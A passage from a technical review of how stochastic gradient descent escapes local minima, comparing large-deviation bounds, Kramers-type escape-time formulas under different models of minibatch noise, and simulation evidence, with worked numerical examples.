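What matters now is the average error over a stretch of many steps, short enough that x hardly moves. The probability that n Gaussian errors average m is about exp(−nm²/2). For coin flips it is about exp(−nI(m)), where

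I(m) = ½(1 + m) log(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) log(1 − m).

With coin-flip errors, I(m) is larger than m²/2 for every nonzero m, and averages beyond 1 are impossible. The minimum action needed to cross the pass rises from 0.5 to about 0.538. This makes the wait about half again as long at η = 0.1, but some 40 times longer at η = 0.01. If the slope anywhere on the way up were steeper than 1, the errors could never overcome it, and SGD would stay in the valley for good.

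Azizian and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the theory directly to SGD's discrete steps. They compute the cost of moving at a given velocity from the full distribution of the error at that point, as in the coin-flip example. They require the error to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its large values are no more likely than those of a Gaussian with some variance σ̄². The cost of climbing ΔL is then at least 2ΔL/σ̄².

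An upper limit on the cost also requires a minimum amount of noise. If the noise is at least as effective at climbing as a Gaussian of variance σ̲², the cost of a climb between neighbouring valleys is at most 2ΔL/σ̲². The upper and lower limits can be far apart. If σ̄² is twice σ̲² and the exponent is 20 for the weaker noise, it is 10 for the stronger, so the estimated wait is between 22,000 and 485 million steps.

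### A graph of minima and saddles

Azizian and colleagues extend the analysis from single crossings to SGD's whole path by reducing the loss to a graph. The nodes are the critical components, the connected sets of points where the gradient is zero. A component may be a single minimum or saddle, or a whole curve of minima. The arrow from component i to component j has weight Bᵢⱼ, the least action of a direct passage from i to j.

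SGD spends nearly all its time near these components, so the sequence of components it visits summarizes a run well. The chance that it goes from component i to component j next is about exp(−Bᵢⱼ/η). Finding the mean time to reach the global minimum then becomes a problem about a random walk on a finite graph, for which Freidlin and Wentzell already had a formula.

The formula compares two ways of choosing arrows. In the first, every component except the target gets one outgoing arrow, such that following the arrows always leads to the target. In the second, there is one arrow fewer, and no route leads from the starting component to the target. The energy E is the cheapest total cost of the first kind minus the cheapest total cost of the second kind. The mean number of steps τ to reach the global minimum satisfies

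exp((E − ε)/η) ≤ τ ≤ exp((E + ε)/η)

for any tolerance ε > 0, once η is small enough.

### The deepest trap sets the mean time

Azizian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a version of the three-hump camel function, a standard test problem with two parameters. It has three valleys in a row. SGD starts in the central valley, at p₃. The global minimum, p₁, is in the western valley, across the pass p₂. The eastern valley, across the pass p₄, has a minimum p₅ that is lower than p₃ but higher than p₁.

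The direct route only has to climb from p₃ to p₂. But SGD may cross p₄ first and fall into the eastern valley, which is deeper than the central one. For equal Gaussian noise, the energy works out as

E = (2/σ²) (L(p₂) − L(p₅)).

The exponent is the height of the western pass above the *eastern* floor, although the two are not adjacent. To see why, suppose the central floor is at height 0, the western pass at 2 and the eastern floor at −3, with T = 0.25. Ignoring prefactors, the outcome depends on the height of the eastern pass as follows.

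| | Eastern pass at height 1 | Eastern pass at height 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the eastern valley before SGD crosses west | about 55 per run | one in about 55 runs |
| Length of each visit | e¹⁶, or 9 million | e²⁴, or 26 billion |
| Mean time to the global minimum | e²⁰, or 485 million | e²⁰, or 485 million |

The height of the eastern pass cancels out of the time SGD takes to cross west. If the pass is low, SGD moves back and forth between the central and eastern valleys many times before it happens to cross west. If the pass is high, SGD rarely enters the eastern valley but takes far longer to get out.

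But the mean can be a poor guide to a single run. With the eastern pass at height 3, about 54 runs out of 55 go straight over the western pass after about e⁸ (3,000) units of time, and the remaining one raises the average to 485 million. Even runs that start at a height of 1.5 on the western side of the western pass take about e¹⁸ units of time on average, because noise carries roughly one in seven of them back over it.

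Azizian and colleagues address starts like this in a second theorem, which averages only over runs that first settle in the valley where they began. This excludes runs that cross a pass immediately, but not those that go the wrong way later. Their bounds also make it very unlikely that a run takes exponentially longer than the mean, but most runs could still be exponentially faster. For a practitioner with a fixed running time, the chance of success within that time is more useful than the mean. *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems on ℝᵈ* (2026) therefore proposes judging an optimiser by the probability that it reaches a satisfactory region in a given time.

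### Five hundred runs per learning rate

Azizian and colleagues tested the prediction by simulation on the camel function. For each of several learning rates, they started 500 runs near p₃, added Gaussian noise with σ = 50 to the gradient, and counted the steps until θ came within 0.01 of the global minimum.

According to the theory, the logarithm of the waiting time plotted against 1/η should be a straight line with slope E. A line with both its slope and height fitted to the data had an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). With the slope fixed at E and only the height fitted, R² was 0.97. At each learning rate, the waiting times formed two clusters, roughly corresponding to runs that went straight to p₁ and runs that first fell into p₅.

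The result is good evidence for the exponent, including the claim that a trap off the direct route determines it. It does not test the prefactor, because the height of the line was fitted. The noise was also artificial, equally strong in both directions and at every point, and the loss has only two parameters and five critical points.

### When the wait is not exponential

A spurious minimum is a local minimum that is not global. Azizian and colleagues prove that E is zero for every starting point if and only if the loss has no spurious minima. The proof uses only the two choices of arrows that define E.

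If there are no spurious minima, every critical component outside the target is a saddle or a maximum, from which SGD can slide down to a global minimum along an arrow of zero weight. Adding one such arrow to the lowest-weight choice of arrows that keeps the start away from the target completes the route. This gives a choice of the first kind with the same total weight, so the difference E is zero.

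If SGD starts at a spurious minimum, every way out goes uphill and so has a positive cost. The lowest-cost choice of arrows that leads from everywhere to the target includes an arrow out of this minimum. Deleting that arrow cuts the start off from the target and lowers the total cost, so E is positive.

A subexponential time may still be long. With E = 0, the theorem rules out growth like exp(0.01/η), but not growth like 1/η¹⁰ or exp(1/√η). Conversely, a positive E may hardly delay a run. For example, a spurious minimum 0.001 deep gives an exponent of only 0.2 at η = 0.01 and σ = 1. Azizian and colleagues bound E by the largest climb that SGD cannot avoid, so a proof that a network's spurious minima are shallow also bounds SGD's convergence time on that network. Their result does not establish whether real networks have deep spurious minima.

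### Reaching the minimum and staying there

A high temperature helps SGD cross passes, but it also keeps the parameters moving once they reach the lowest minimum. This conflict can be severe when the loss has many parameters. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) studies a loss that is a sum of d copies of the same one-parameter function, one for each coordinate, and starts every coordinate in a spurious minimum. Bringing the total loss within q of its lowest value requires a learning rate of order q/d, and at that rate the mean time to get there grows exponentially with d.

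A rough calculation explains the dependence. At temperature T, the fluctuations of each coordinate add about T/2 to the loss, so d coordinates add dησ²/4. Keeping this sum below q requires η < 4q/(dσ²). If each coordinate must climb a barrier of height h, the exponent 2h/(ησ²) is then at least hd/(2q). For h = 0.25 and q = 1, this lower bound is 12.5 when d = 100 and 125 when d = 1,000. The corresponding waits, again without prefactors, are about 270,000 and 2 × 10⁵⁴ steps.

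A learning rate that falls during training avoids the conflict, because large early steps can carry the coordinates over their barriers and smaller later steps can let them settle. The paper finds that the gain can be exponential.

The best-known guarantee for a falling temperature is much less encouraging. Hu and colleagues quote a theorem on simulated annealing, a method that cools a random search gradually. If the diffusion's noise variance per unit of time falls as γ/log(2 + t), with γ large enough, the probability of being near a global minimum tends to one. The temperature at time t is then γ/(2 log(2 + t)), so the waiting time exp(ΔL/T) equals (2 + t)^(2ΔL/γ). As long as γ is greater than 2ΔL, this is shorter than the time already elapsed, and the run can still escape. But halving the temperature means squaring the time, so a run that reaches some temperature at t = 10⁶ reaches half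 that temperature only at t = 10¹². Hu and colleagues suggest imitating the schedule by increasing the batch size in proportion to log t, up to a practical maximum. The theorem doesn't cover faster cooling, which any practical schedule needs.

### How small is a small learning rate?

The bounds of Azizian and colleagues match in the exponent but can be far apart. With E = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, they are e⁴⁵ and e⁵⁵ steps, which differ by a factor of about 22,000.

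Like the theorems behind Kramers' formula, this one holds only once η is small enough, and judging by the proof, η may have to be tiny. An error in the cost of a single transition can produce an error in E up to 3 × 4ʳ times as large, where r is the number of critical components outside the target. This factor is 768 for the camel function, which has r = 4, and about 3 × 10¹² when r = 20. The true error is probably much smaller, but for a loss with many critical components, the proof guarantees little at learning rates used in practice.

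The number of parameters raises a similar difficulty. Hu and colleagues point out that a network might have d = 10⁶ parameters and a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁴, so that dη = 100, far from the limit that the theorems describe. They wrote in 2017 that there was no mathematical theory for large dη.

The lower bound has an additional condition on the attracting strength of the global minimum. This strength is the largest value of μR², where R is the radius of a region around the minimum and μ measures how strongly the slope pulls SGD back towards the minimum there. The condition is needed because the proof uses SGD's position only once every 1/η steps, so it would overestimate the arrival time if a run reached the target and left between those steps. A strong pull makes this unlikely.

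As stated, the condition requires μR² to be nearly three million for the camel function at σ = 50, but the actual value is at most about a dozen. The requirement is this large mostly because the proof uses an arbitrary margin of 1, where any positive number would work. Two other assumptions also fail, because the function's gradient steepens without limit and Gaussian errors have no maximum size. The simulated times follow the formula anyway, which suggests that these conditions are needed more for the proof than for the result.

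One step of the proof is also too strong. It bounds the probability that SGD ever leaves the neighbourhood of the target after arriving, but under persistent noise SGD normally leaves eventually, as it does any other valley. The gap looks repairable, because the argument seems to require SGD to stay only until its position is next recorded in the proof, some multiple of 1/η steps later, and a bound of this kind is reasonable over so short a time.

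### Directions without noise

Hu and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues both assume noise in every direction. Minibatch noise cannot meet this assumption in a network with more parameters than training examples. Barbieri and colleagues point out that the deviations of the single-example gradients from their mean add up to zero, so n examples produce noise in at most n − 1 independent directions. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples therefore has at least 950,001 directions without noise at a given point.

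The mean exit time from a bounded region is still finite, because the upper bound of Barbieri and colleagues needs noise along only one direction. If the slope in the region is at most M, the region fits in a ball of radius R, and the temperature along one fixed direction is at least T everywhere, then the bound in units of t is

(1/M) (exp(2M(R + 1)²/T) − 1).

For the double well between x = −1.5 and the pass at x = 0, the bound's exponent is about 11.5/T, while the true exponent is 0.25/T. At T = 0.05, the bound is around 10⁹⁹ and the actual time is a few hundred.

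SGD can also leave a region without reaching another valley. Suppose the loss from the first section, with its western and eastern valleys, has noise only along y, the north-south direction. The noise will eventually carry θ out of any small disc around the western floor, as the bound guarantees. But x and y do not affect each other in this loss, so x follows noiseless descent and stays at −1. SGD therefore never reaches the eastern valley, where the loss is lower. In large-deviations terms, every path between the valleys has infinite action.

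A lack of noise in one direction matters less if the slope couples that direction to a noisy one. In a valley that runs diagonally, a push along y changes the slope along x, so the noise spreads to x as well. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the noise reaches every direction exactly when no eigenvector of the Hessian lies entirely within the noiseless directions, which is Hörmander's condition. The example with noise only along y fails this condition because the x-axis is a noiseless eigenvector. If the condition holds, the distribution of θ converges to a single long-run form with some spread in every direction. If it fails, the distribution can collapse to a point along the directions that the noise never reaches.

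The question is open for general losses. Barbieri and colleagues show that under degenerate noise, SGD has at least one stationary distribution, which is a distribution that further training leaves unchanged. They do not show that it is the only one or that SGD converges to it, so the valley where a run starts might affect its outcome no matter how long it trains.

Adding a little independent Gaussian noise to every parameter at every step supplies noise in the directions that lacked it. Barbieri and colleagues apply a recent theorem to this modified algorithm and find that its diffusion has a unique stationary distribution, which it approaches exponentially fast. The theorem does not give the rate explicitly, and with several deep valleys the rate may be exponentially small. The added noise makes the lowest minimum reachable in principle, but it also sets the temperature in any direction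 where it is the only noise, so the wait can still be impractically long if the added noise is weak.

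## How does minibatch noise change the estimate?

Kramers' formula assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. Minibatch noise is usually strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and it often weakens as the loss falls. Both differences change the temperature T in the exponent, so they can affect the escape time far more than the curvatures in Kramers' prefactor do.

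### Why sharp directions are noisy

Take a model with one parameter z and two possible labels, 0 and 1. It gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its loss on an example is the negative log-likelihood (usually called cross-entropy for classifiers), which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The gradient is −(1 − p) on an example with label 1 and p on an example with label 0. The second derivative is p(1 − p) on both.

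At the minimum, p equals the share of examples with label 1. The average gradient is zero there, and the variance of the single-example gradients is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is exactly the curvature. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by B, so the noise covariance C equals H/B, where H is the Hessian.

*A Walk with SGD* (2018) gives the general derivation. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer on example i, and gᵢ the gradient of −log pᵢ. Differentiating twice gives

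H = average of gᵢgᵢᵀ − average of ∇²pᵢ/pᵢ.

At a minimum, the first average is the covariance Σ of the single-example gradients. The second is close to zero if the answers in the data occur as often as the model predicts. This is because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the parameters are, so their second derivatives add up to zero. What remains is

C ≈ H/B.

Xie and colleagues checked this relation on a small network trained to read handwritten digits. They compared the entries of C and H/B, using the Hessian's eigenvectors as axes, and found a correlation of up to 0.999. Even in an untrained network, the relation held approximately. According to *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), other researchers found a close match in a convolutional image network and a reasonably good one in a transformer, the architecture behind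 language models.

### Where the relation is weak

The derivation assumes that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, which isn't true of a network that has memorised its training labels. Suppose the network gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Each example's squared gradient is then 0.01² times the matrix ∇z∇zᵀ, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the parameters, while its curvature is mainly 0.0099 times the same matrix. The noise covariance is therefore only about a hundredth of H/B.

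*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) argues that deep networks usually violate the conditions for C = H/B, and finds that C is instead proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians. The memorising network roughly fits this, since 0.01² is close to 0.0099². Sharp directions are still noisier, but the noise grows faster than the curvature.

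*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) finds that label errors in linear networks mix the directions of the data, so the spectrum of the minibatch noise generally differs from that of the Hessian.

For escape, the most serious weakness of the relation between the noise covariance and the Hessian is at the saddle point, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) points out that the relation is justified near a global minimum but less justified at other points where the gradient is zero.

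### Two temperatures on one climb

Xie and colleagues repeat Kramers' calculation with C = H/B near the minimum a. At the pass b they replace each eigenvalue of the Hessian by its absolute value, so that the covariance is valid. With a single parameter, putting these variances into T = ησ²/2 gives two temperatures:

T_a = ηH_a/(2B) and T_b = η|H_b|/(2B).

They assign T_a to a share s of the climb and T_b to the rest. Since the density of runs falls by a factor of e for every T climbed, the density at the pass is

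exp(−sΔL/T_a − (1 − s)ΔL/T_b)

times the density at the minimum. The population of the valley depends on T_a, and the current over the pass on T_b. Dividing one by the other gives the escape rate

(1/2π) √(T_b H_a|H_b|/T_a) exp(−sΔL/T_a − (1 − s)ΔL/T_b).

T_b/T_a equals |H_b|/H_a, so the square root is simply |H_b|.

Extra parameters change very little. In a direction with curvature Hᵢ, the runs spread over a width of √(Tᵢ/Hᵢ) = √(η/(2B)), which doesn't depend on the curvature. A sharp direction pulls runs back harder but also kicks them harder, and the two effects cancel. The widths at the minimum and at the pass are therefore equal, and the determinants of the Eyring-Kramers formula drop out:

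τ = (2π/|H_be|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/H_ae + (1 − s)/|H_be|)].

As before, τ is in units of t. The new symbols have these meanings:

- e is the escape direction, the downhill axis at the pass.
- H_ae is the curvature at the minimum along e, and H_be is the negative curvature at the pass along e.
- s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path.

The theory doesn't determine s, which affects the exponent whenever the curvatures H_ae and |H_be| differ. With B = 128, η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.02, H_ae = 10 and |H_be| = 2, the exponent could be anywhere between 5 and 26.

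The parameter s also obscures a problem with the noise model between the minimum and the pass. The curvature along the route is positive at the minimum and negative at the pass, so it must cross zero in between. If the noise followed |H|/B all the way, it would vanish at that point while the slope still pushed the run back toward the minimum, and no run would get past. Real minibatch noise presumably doesn't vanish there. The formula gives a finite time because it uses the noise only at the two ends of the climb.

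### Sharpness moves into the exponent

Suppose every curvature doubles while the barrier stays the same. Under equal noise, the escape time halves, because curvature affects only the prefactor. Under the formula of Xie and colleagues, both the prefactor and the exponent halve. If the exponent was 20, the escape time falls by a factor of about 44,000.

Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD favours flat minima over sharp ones exponentially, whereas gradient descent with noise added equally in every direction favours them only by a power of the sharpness. In the long run, the optimiser divides its time between two neighbouring valleys in proportion to their escape times.

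For example, suppose a pass 0.05 high separates two equally deep valleys. The curvature is 10 in the flat valley, 20 in the sharp one and 10 (in absolute value) at the pass. With B = 128, η = 0.1 and s = ½, the exponent is 12.8 for the flat valley and 9.6 for the sharp one, so SGD eventually spends 96% of its time in the flat valley. With a single parameter and weak noise of equal strength in both valleys, the share would be 59%.

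The flat valley's eventual share matters only if training lasts long enough to reach it. In this example, leaving the sharp valley takes about 93,000 steps. Doubling the batch size raises the flat valley's eventual share to 99.8%, but it also increases the escape time to 1.4 billion steps. Xie and colleagues use this slowdown to explain why large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima.

### With squared loss, noise also depends on height

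For squared loss, the noise follows more directly from the errors. Let fᵢ be the model's output on example i, yᵢ the target and ℓᵢ = ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)² the loss. The gradient is (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ, so

gᵢgᵢᵀ = 2ℓᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, assume that the size of the error on an example is unrelated to its ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. The average of the product is then the product of the averages. The average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ is close to the Hessian, at least for the large eigenvalues, which gives

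C(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H/B,

with H taken at the minimum. The noise is aligned with the curvature, as before, but its strength now rises and falls with the loss.

The two relations for C agree at L = ½. Apart from a constant, squared loss is the negative log-likelihood of a model with Gaussian errors of variance 1. The actual mean squared error is 2L, which equals that variance when L = ½. At a loss of 0.005, the mean squared error is 0.01, so the noise is a hundredth of the value given by C = H/B.

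Mori and colleagues measured the total noise in two image classifiers trained with squared loss and found it roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on, because ∇fᵢ was still changing. With cross-entropy, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training and to the square of the loss once the loss was very small. The memorising network's noise also scales with the square of the loss, because when every correct label has probability 1 − q, with q small, the loss is about q and the squared gradients are proportional to q².

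### A clock that runs at the speed of the loss

To find the escape time, start with one direction, in which the curvature at the minimum is h (the same quantity as H_ae). The diffusion is

dX = −L′(X) dt + √(2ηhL(X)/B) dW.

Kramers' formula doesn't apply directly, because the noise changes with X. Mori and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing t with a new time u, which advances by L(X) dt when t advances by dt, so it advances faster where the loss is higher. Per unit of u, the slope moves X at a velocity of −L′/L, which is minus the derivative of log L, and the noise has a constant variance of 2ηh/B.

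On the new clock, X therefore follows an ordinary Langevin diffusion in the landscape log L at the constant temperature ηh/B. The path through parameter space is the same as before, and only its timing has changed. The barrier is now log L(b) − log L(a), so Kramers' exponent becomes

(B/(ηh)) log[L(b)/L(a)].

The exponent is the same in the original time variable. At loss L, the local temperature is ηhL/B, and a small increase dL in the loss lowers the log density by dL divided by this temperature. Integrating from L(a) to L(b) gives a total decrease of [B/(ηh)] ln[L(b)/L(a)].

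The other noisy directions contribute a further factor. In each of them the runs spread over a width of about √(ηL/B), which is larger at the pass because the loss is higher there. With n large eigenvalues in total, n − 1 directions widen the pass in this way. Returning to the original clock, Mori and colleagues obtain

escape rate ≈ (√(h|h_b|)/2π) [L(b)/L(a)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where h_b is the negative curvature at the pass. They leave out the nearly flat directions, where this noise is negligible. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they don't need noise proportional to |H| at the pass, but they do assume that the Hessian's main directions stay the same throughout the basin.

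A larger n makes escape faster. If n exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), the formula's exponent changes sign, and Mori and colleagues conclude that the minimum is unstable. This is probably a feedback effect, in which noise in each direction raises the loss and the higher loss strengthens the noise in all directions.

### A power law that is still exponential in B/η

Huang and Deng describe this result as giving a "power-law rather than exponential dependence on the learning rate". That is a mistake. The power law is in the ratio of the losses, and the learning rate is part of the power. The main factor in the escape time can be written either way:

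[L(b)/L(a)]^(B/(ηh)) = exp[(B/(ηh)) log(L(b)/L(a))].

For fixed losses and curvatures, the wait grows exponentially in B/η, as it does in Kramers' formula.

Suppose the loss at the pass is twice the loss at the minimum, with h = 10, n = 20 and η = 0.1. The escape time then contains the factor 2¹¹⁹ at B = 128 and 2²⁴⁷ at B = 256. Halving the learning rate has the same effect on this factor as doubling the batch size. At B = 128, a 10% higher loss at the pass multiplies the escape time by 1.1¹¹⁹, or about 84,000.

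### One barrier, two estimates

Let B = 128 and η = 0.1, and let the loss rise from 0.1 at the minimum to 0.2 at the pass. The curvature along the escape direction is 10 at the minimum and −10 at the pass, and there are n = 20 large eigenvalues.

Since the two curvatures have the same size, s drops out of the formula of Xie and colleagues. The exponent is

2 × 128 × 0.1/(0.1 × 10) = 25.6,

and the mean wait is about 8 × 10¹¹ steps. In the formula of Mori and colleagues, B/(ηh) is 128 and the full power is 128 + 1 − 10 = 119. The wait is about 4 × 10³⁶ steps, longer by a factor of 5 × 10²⁴.

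The two estimates have identical prefactors, so the gap between them comes from the temperature. In Xie and colleagues' estimate, T is 0.0039 along the climb. In Mori and colleagues' estimate, T is 0.0008 at the minimum and 0.0016 at the pass, because the loss is well below ½. The lower temperature raises the main exponent from 25.6 to 88.7. The 20 noisy directions shorten the estimated escape time by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, which barely narrows the gap.

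The two estimates nearly agree when the loss is near ½. For a small barrier, log[L(b)/L(a)] is about ΔL/L(a), so the exponent of Mori and colleagues is about BΔL/(ηhL(a)). At L(a) = ½ this is 2BΔL/(ηh), the exponent of Xie and colleagues for equal curvatures. If the same barrier of 0.1 runs from a loss of 0.45 to 0.55, the main exponent is 25.7 for Mori and colleagues and 25.6 for Xie and colleagues.

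The next table keeps the barrier at 0.1 and lowers the minimum. The exponents for Mori and colleagues include the effect of n.

| Loss at the minimum | Exponent, Xie and colleagues | Exponent, Mori and colleagues | Mean wait in steps, Mori's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 82.5 | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.01 | 25.6 | 285 | 5 × 10¹²⁴ |
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 549 | 2 × 10²³⁹ |
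| 0 | 25.6 | infinite | never |

For a network trained on squared loss, Mori and colleagues' estimate is more credible because it is derived from the errors. For cross-entropy, neither relation holds throughout training. If the temperature is proportional to L², summing the small climbs as before gives an exponent proportional to 1/L(a) − 1/L(b), which grows even faster as the loss at the minimum approaches zero.

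### No loss, no noise

At a minimum with zero squared loss, the error on every example is zero, so the minibatch noise vanishes and SGD that arrives exactly there never leaves. The relation C = H/B fails there because H can still be large, so it gives a finite escape time when the true one is infinite.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero when the outputs are finite, so the minibatch noise shrinks without disappearing. Other sources of noise can also keep SGD moving. Huang and Deng give the example of randomly changing the labels at each step, which produces nonzero gradients even where the loss on the true labels is zero.

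Squared loss cannot fall below zero, so getting stuck there does not hurt the fit to the training data. But it does limit how well minibatch noise can explain flat minima, because the noise cannot move SGD from a sharp perfect fit to a flat one. If SGD tends to end at flat perfect fits, the selection must happen earlier, while the loss is still positive.

### The 2020 model covers both cases

Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, had already let the noise grow with distance from the minimum. Different minibatches disagree about the slope at the minimum and also about the curvature. The disagreement about curvature matters more the further x moves away from a. In one dimension, they take the variance of the gradient error to be

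σ_g + σ_H(x − a)²,

where σ_g is the variance of the minibatch slope at the minimum and σ_H the variance of the minibatch curvature. Their measurements around minima of two image networks fitted a quadratic curve well, with the least noise close to the minimum.

If the basin is quadratic, (x − a)² is proportional to the climb, so the temperature rises linearly with the loss. Adding up the small climbs gives an escape time whose main factor is

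[1 + 2ΔL/(κησ_g)]^κ, with κ = H_a/(ησ_H).

When σ_H is very small, the noise is nearly constant, κ is very large, and this becomes exp(2ΔL/(ησ_g)), the factor in Kramers' formula. When σ_g = 2L(a)h/B and σ_H = h²/B, the noise is proportional to the loss, κ is B/(ηh), and the bracket is L(b)/L(a), as in the formula of Mori and colleagues.

The two results still differ slightly in one dimension. Meng and colleagues have a total power of κ − ½, and Mori and colleagues have κ + ½. The two groups use different conventions for noise that varies with position. Mori and colleagues evaluate the noise strength at the start of each step, as SGD does.

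Meng and colleagues emphasise that the escape time is only polynomial in the barrier height, which is true at fixed κ. However, σ_g and σ_H both shrink as 1/B, so κ is proportional to B/η and the bracketed term depends on neither B nor η. The exponent is 128 in the worked example.

Under their formula, SGD escapes sharp minima sooner than flat ones only if the noise grows with the curvature. If σ_g and σ_H stay fixed while H_a increases, κ increases and escape over a high barrier takes longer.

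### A different power of sharpness

Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, avoid two assumptions of Xie and colleagues: that the runs have settled in the valley and that they leave along a straight path. They use large-deviation theory to study exit from a region where the loss is exactly quadratic and C = H/B. Their exponent is

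(B/η) × [2ΔL/√λ_max ± A(√λ_max − √λ_min)],

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H and A is an unspecified constant. Sharpness still speeds up escape, but through its square root. Without the error term, the exponent in the worked example is 81. That this is close to the result of Mori and colleagues is a coincidence.

The square root comes from the definition of a path's action, which measures how unlikely the path is. For Gaussian errors with covariance C, the action should weight the errors by C⁻¹, but Ibayashi and Imaizumi use C^(−1/2). In one dimension, their definition divides the squared error by the standard deviation instead of the variance.

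With C⁻¹, completing the square as for equal noise gives the exact exponent for their setting, (B/η)r², where r is the distance from the minimum to the nearest point on the region's edge. If the loss is ΔL above the minimum everywhere on the edge, the nearest point lies in the sharpest direction and r² = 2ΔL/λ_max. The exponent is then 2BΔL/(ηλ_max), which is inversely proportional to the sharpness λ_max. In the worked example, both this exponent and that of Xie and colleagues equal 25.6.

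The bounds may also be nearly uninformative for a network with some very sharp and some nearly flat directions, because the error term grows with √λ_max while the main term shrinks. A purely quadratic region contains no pass between basins, so SGD may leave it without reaching another basin.

### How far the preference for flat minima goes

Other work supports the idea that SGD tends to settle in flat minima when its noise depends on curvature. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* models a flat valley next to a sharp one. In this model, SGD noise effectively multiplies the flat valley's depth by √γ and divides the sharp valley's depth by the same factor, where γ is the ratio of their flatness. At γ = 4, the flat valley is effectively twice as deep and the sharp one half as deep.

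SGD doesn't always favor flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) exactly solves a model whose global minima form a connected set with a wide range of sharpness. SGD selects one particular sharpness, which depends on how unevenly the label noise is spread over the outputs and may be higher or lower than the one gradient descent reaches. Escape times don't determine the outcome here, because SGD can move along the connected set without climbing a barrier.

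A flatter minimum may also represent the same function as a sharper one, with different weights. In the two-weight model with loss (uv − 1)², the model computes the same function at u = v = 1 as at u = 10, v = 0.1, but the largest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second.

### What the formulas agree on

The table compares the main exponents, without the corrections for n. It writes μ for the absolute value of H_be.

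| Formula | Variance along the escape direction | Main exponent | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramers | σ² everywhere | 2ΔL/(ησ²) | depends on σ² |
| Xie and colleagues | H_ae/B, then μ/B | (2BΔL/η)(s/H_ae + (1 − s)/μ) | 25.6 |
| Mori and colleagues | 2Lh/B | (B/(ηh)) log[L(b)/L(a)] | 88.7 |
| Meng and colleagues | σ_g + σ_H(x − a)² | κ log[1 + 2ΔL/(κησ_g)] | 88.7 with Mori's noise |
| Ibayashi and Imaizumi | H/B | 2BΔL/(η√λ_max) | 81 |

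In every row, a higher pass lengthens the escape time, and the exponent is proportional to B/η when the losses and curvatures are fixed. For Kramers, this is because σ² shrinks as 1/B. Sharper escape directions also shorten the escape time exponentially whenever the noise grows with the curvature.

The formulas are hard to tell apart by experiment because they all predict a nearly straight line when the logarithm of the escape time is plotted against B/η. Ersoy and Wiesner note that the straight line in their own data still holds under the correction by Mori and colleagues. An experiment can distinguish the formulas only by keeping the barrier fixed and varying either the sharpness or the loss at the minimum.

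## Do measured escape times follow the formulas?

Researchers have timed escapes on test functions, in small networks and in a network they deliberately trapped. In every experiment, the escape time grew roughly exponentially as the learning rate fell, as the formulas predict. Most of these experiments are weaker evidence about barriers, because the researchers stopped timing at a boundary they chose rather than at a pass between two basins.

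### A hundred escapes at each setting

Xie and colleagues began with the Styblinski-Tang function, a standard test problem that adds up one copy of the same two-valley function for each parameter. They used ten parameters and shifted the function by a random amount for each training example, so the noise came from sampling data. The noise in the three-hump camel simulation was artificial. Each run started at the lowest minimum and ended when any parameter passed the top of its barrier. Since the parameters do not affect each other, a run amounts to ten simultaneous one-parameter escapes, and the measured time is that of the fastest.

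They repeated each setting 100 times, which gives the mean wait to within about 20%, a small error given that waits ranged from 50 to 100,000 steps across their experiments. The logarithm of the escape rate was nearly linear in the batch size, in 1/η and in the inverse of the sharpness, with correlations above 0.99. They tested only for linearity and did not compare the slopes with the formula, although the barrier and curvatures of this function are easy to calculate.

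The same relations held in networks with one hidden layer of ten units. Xie and colleagues trained these on four small data sets of handwriting in a medieval Bible, banknotes, fetal heart traces and faults in electric motors. They first trained each network for 200 to 1,000 passes through the data to bring it near a minimum. They then counted a run as escaped once any parameter had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value. They did not know which valleys lay within this range, or whether a run that left it had crossed a saddle point.

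A run can leave a box without crossing a barrier. In a single quadratic bowl with noise covariance C = H/B, the exponent for reaching a distance r from the minimum is Br²/η, which is also linear in B and 1/η. Xie and colleagues ran one such test on logistic regression, where the loss is convex and so has only one valley, yet the escape rates followed the same straight lines. Running noiseless descent from the point where each run left the box would show whether the run had also left the basin, since descent would return to the original minimum if it had not. They do not report this simple check.

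The learning-rate and sharpness tests on the four data sets used a batch size of 1, where the researchers say the Gaussian approximation is least reliable. The plotted lines were still straight, so the exact shape of the noise may matter little for escape times of this length.

### Sharpness as a change of units

To compare sharp and flat minima with the same barrier, Xie and colleagues multiplied every parameter by √k before it entered the loss, so that L(θ) = f(√k θ). This multiplies every curvature by k and leaves the barrier height alone. The result looks like independent support for their claim that SGD leaves sharp minima exponentially faster, but it follows from the change of units. Let φ = √k θ. One step of SGD on θ changes φ to

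φ − ηk∇f(φ),

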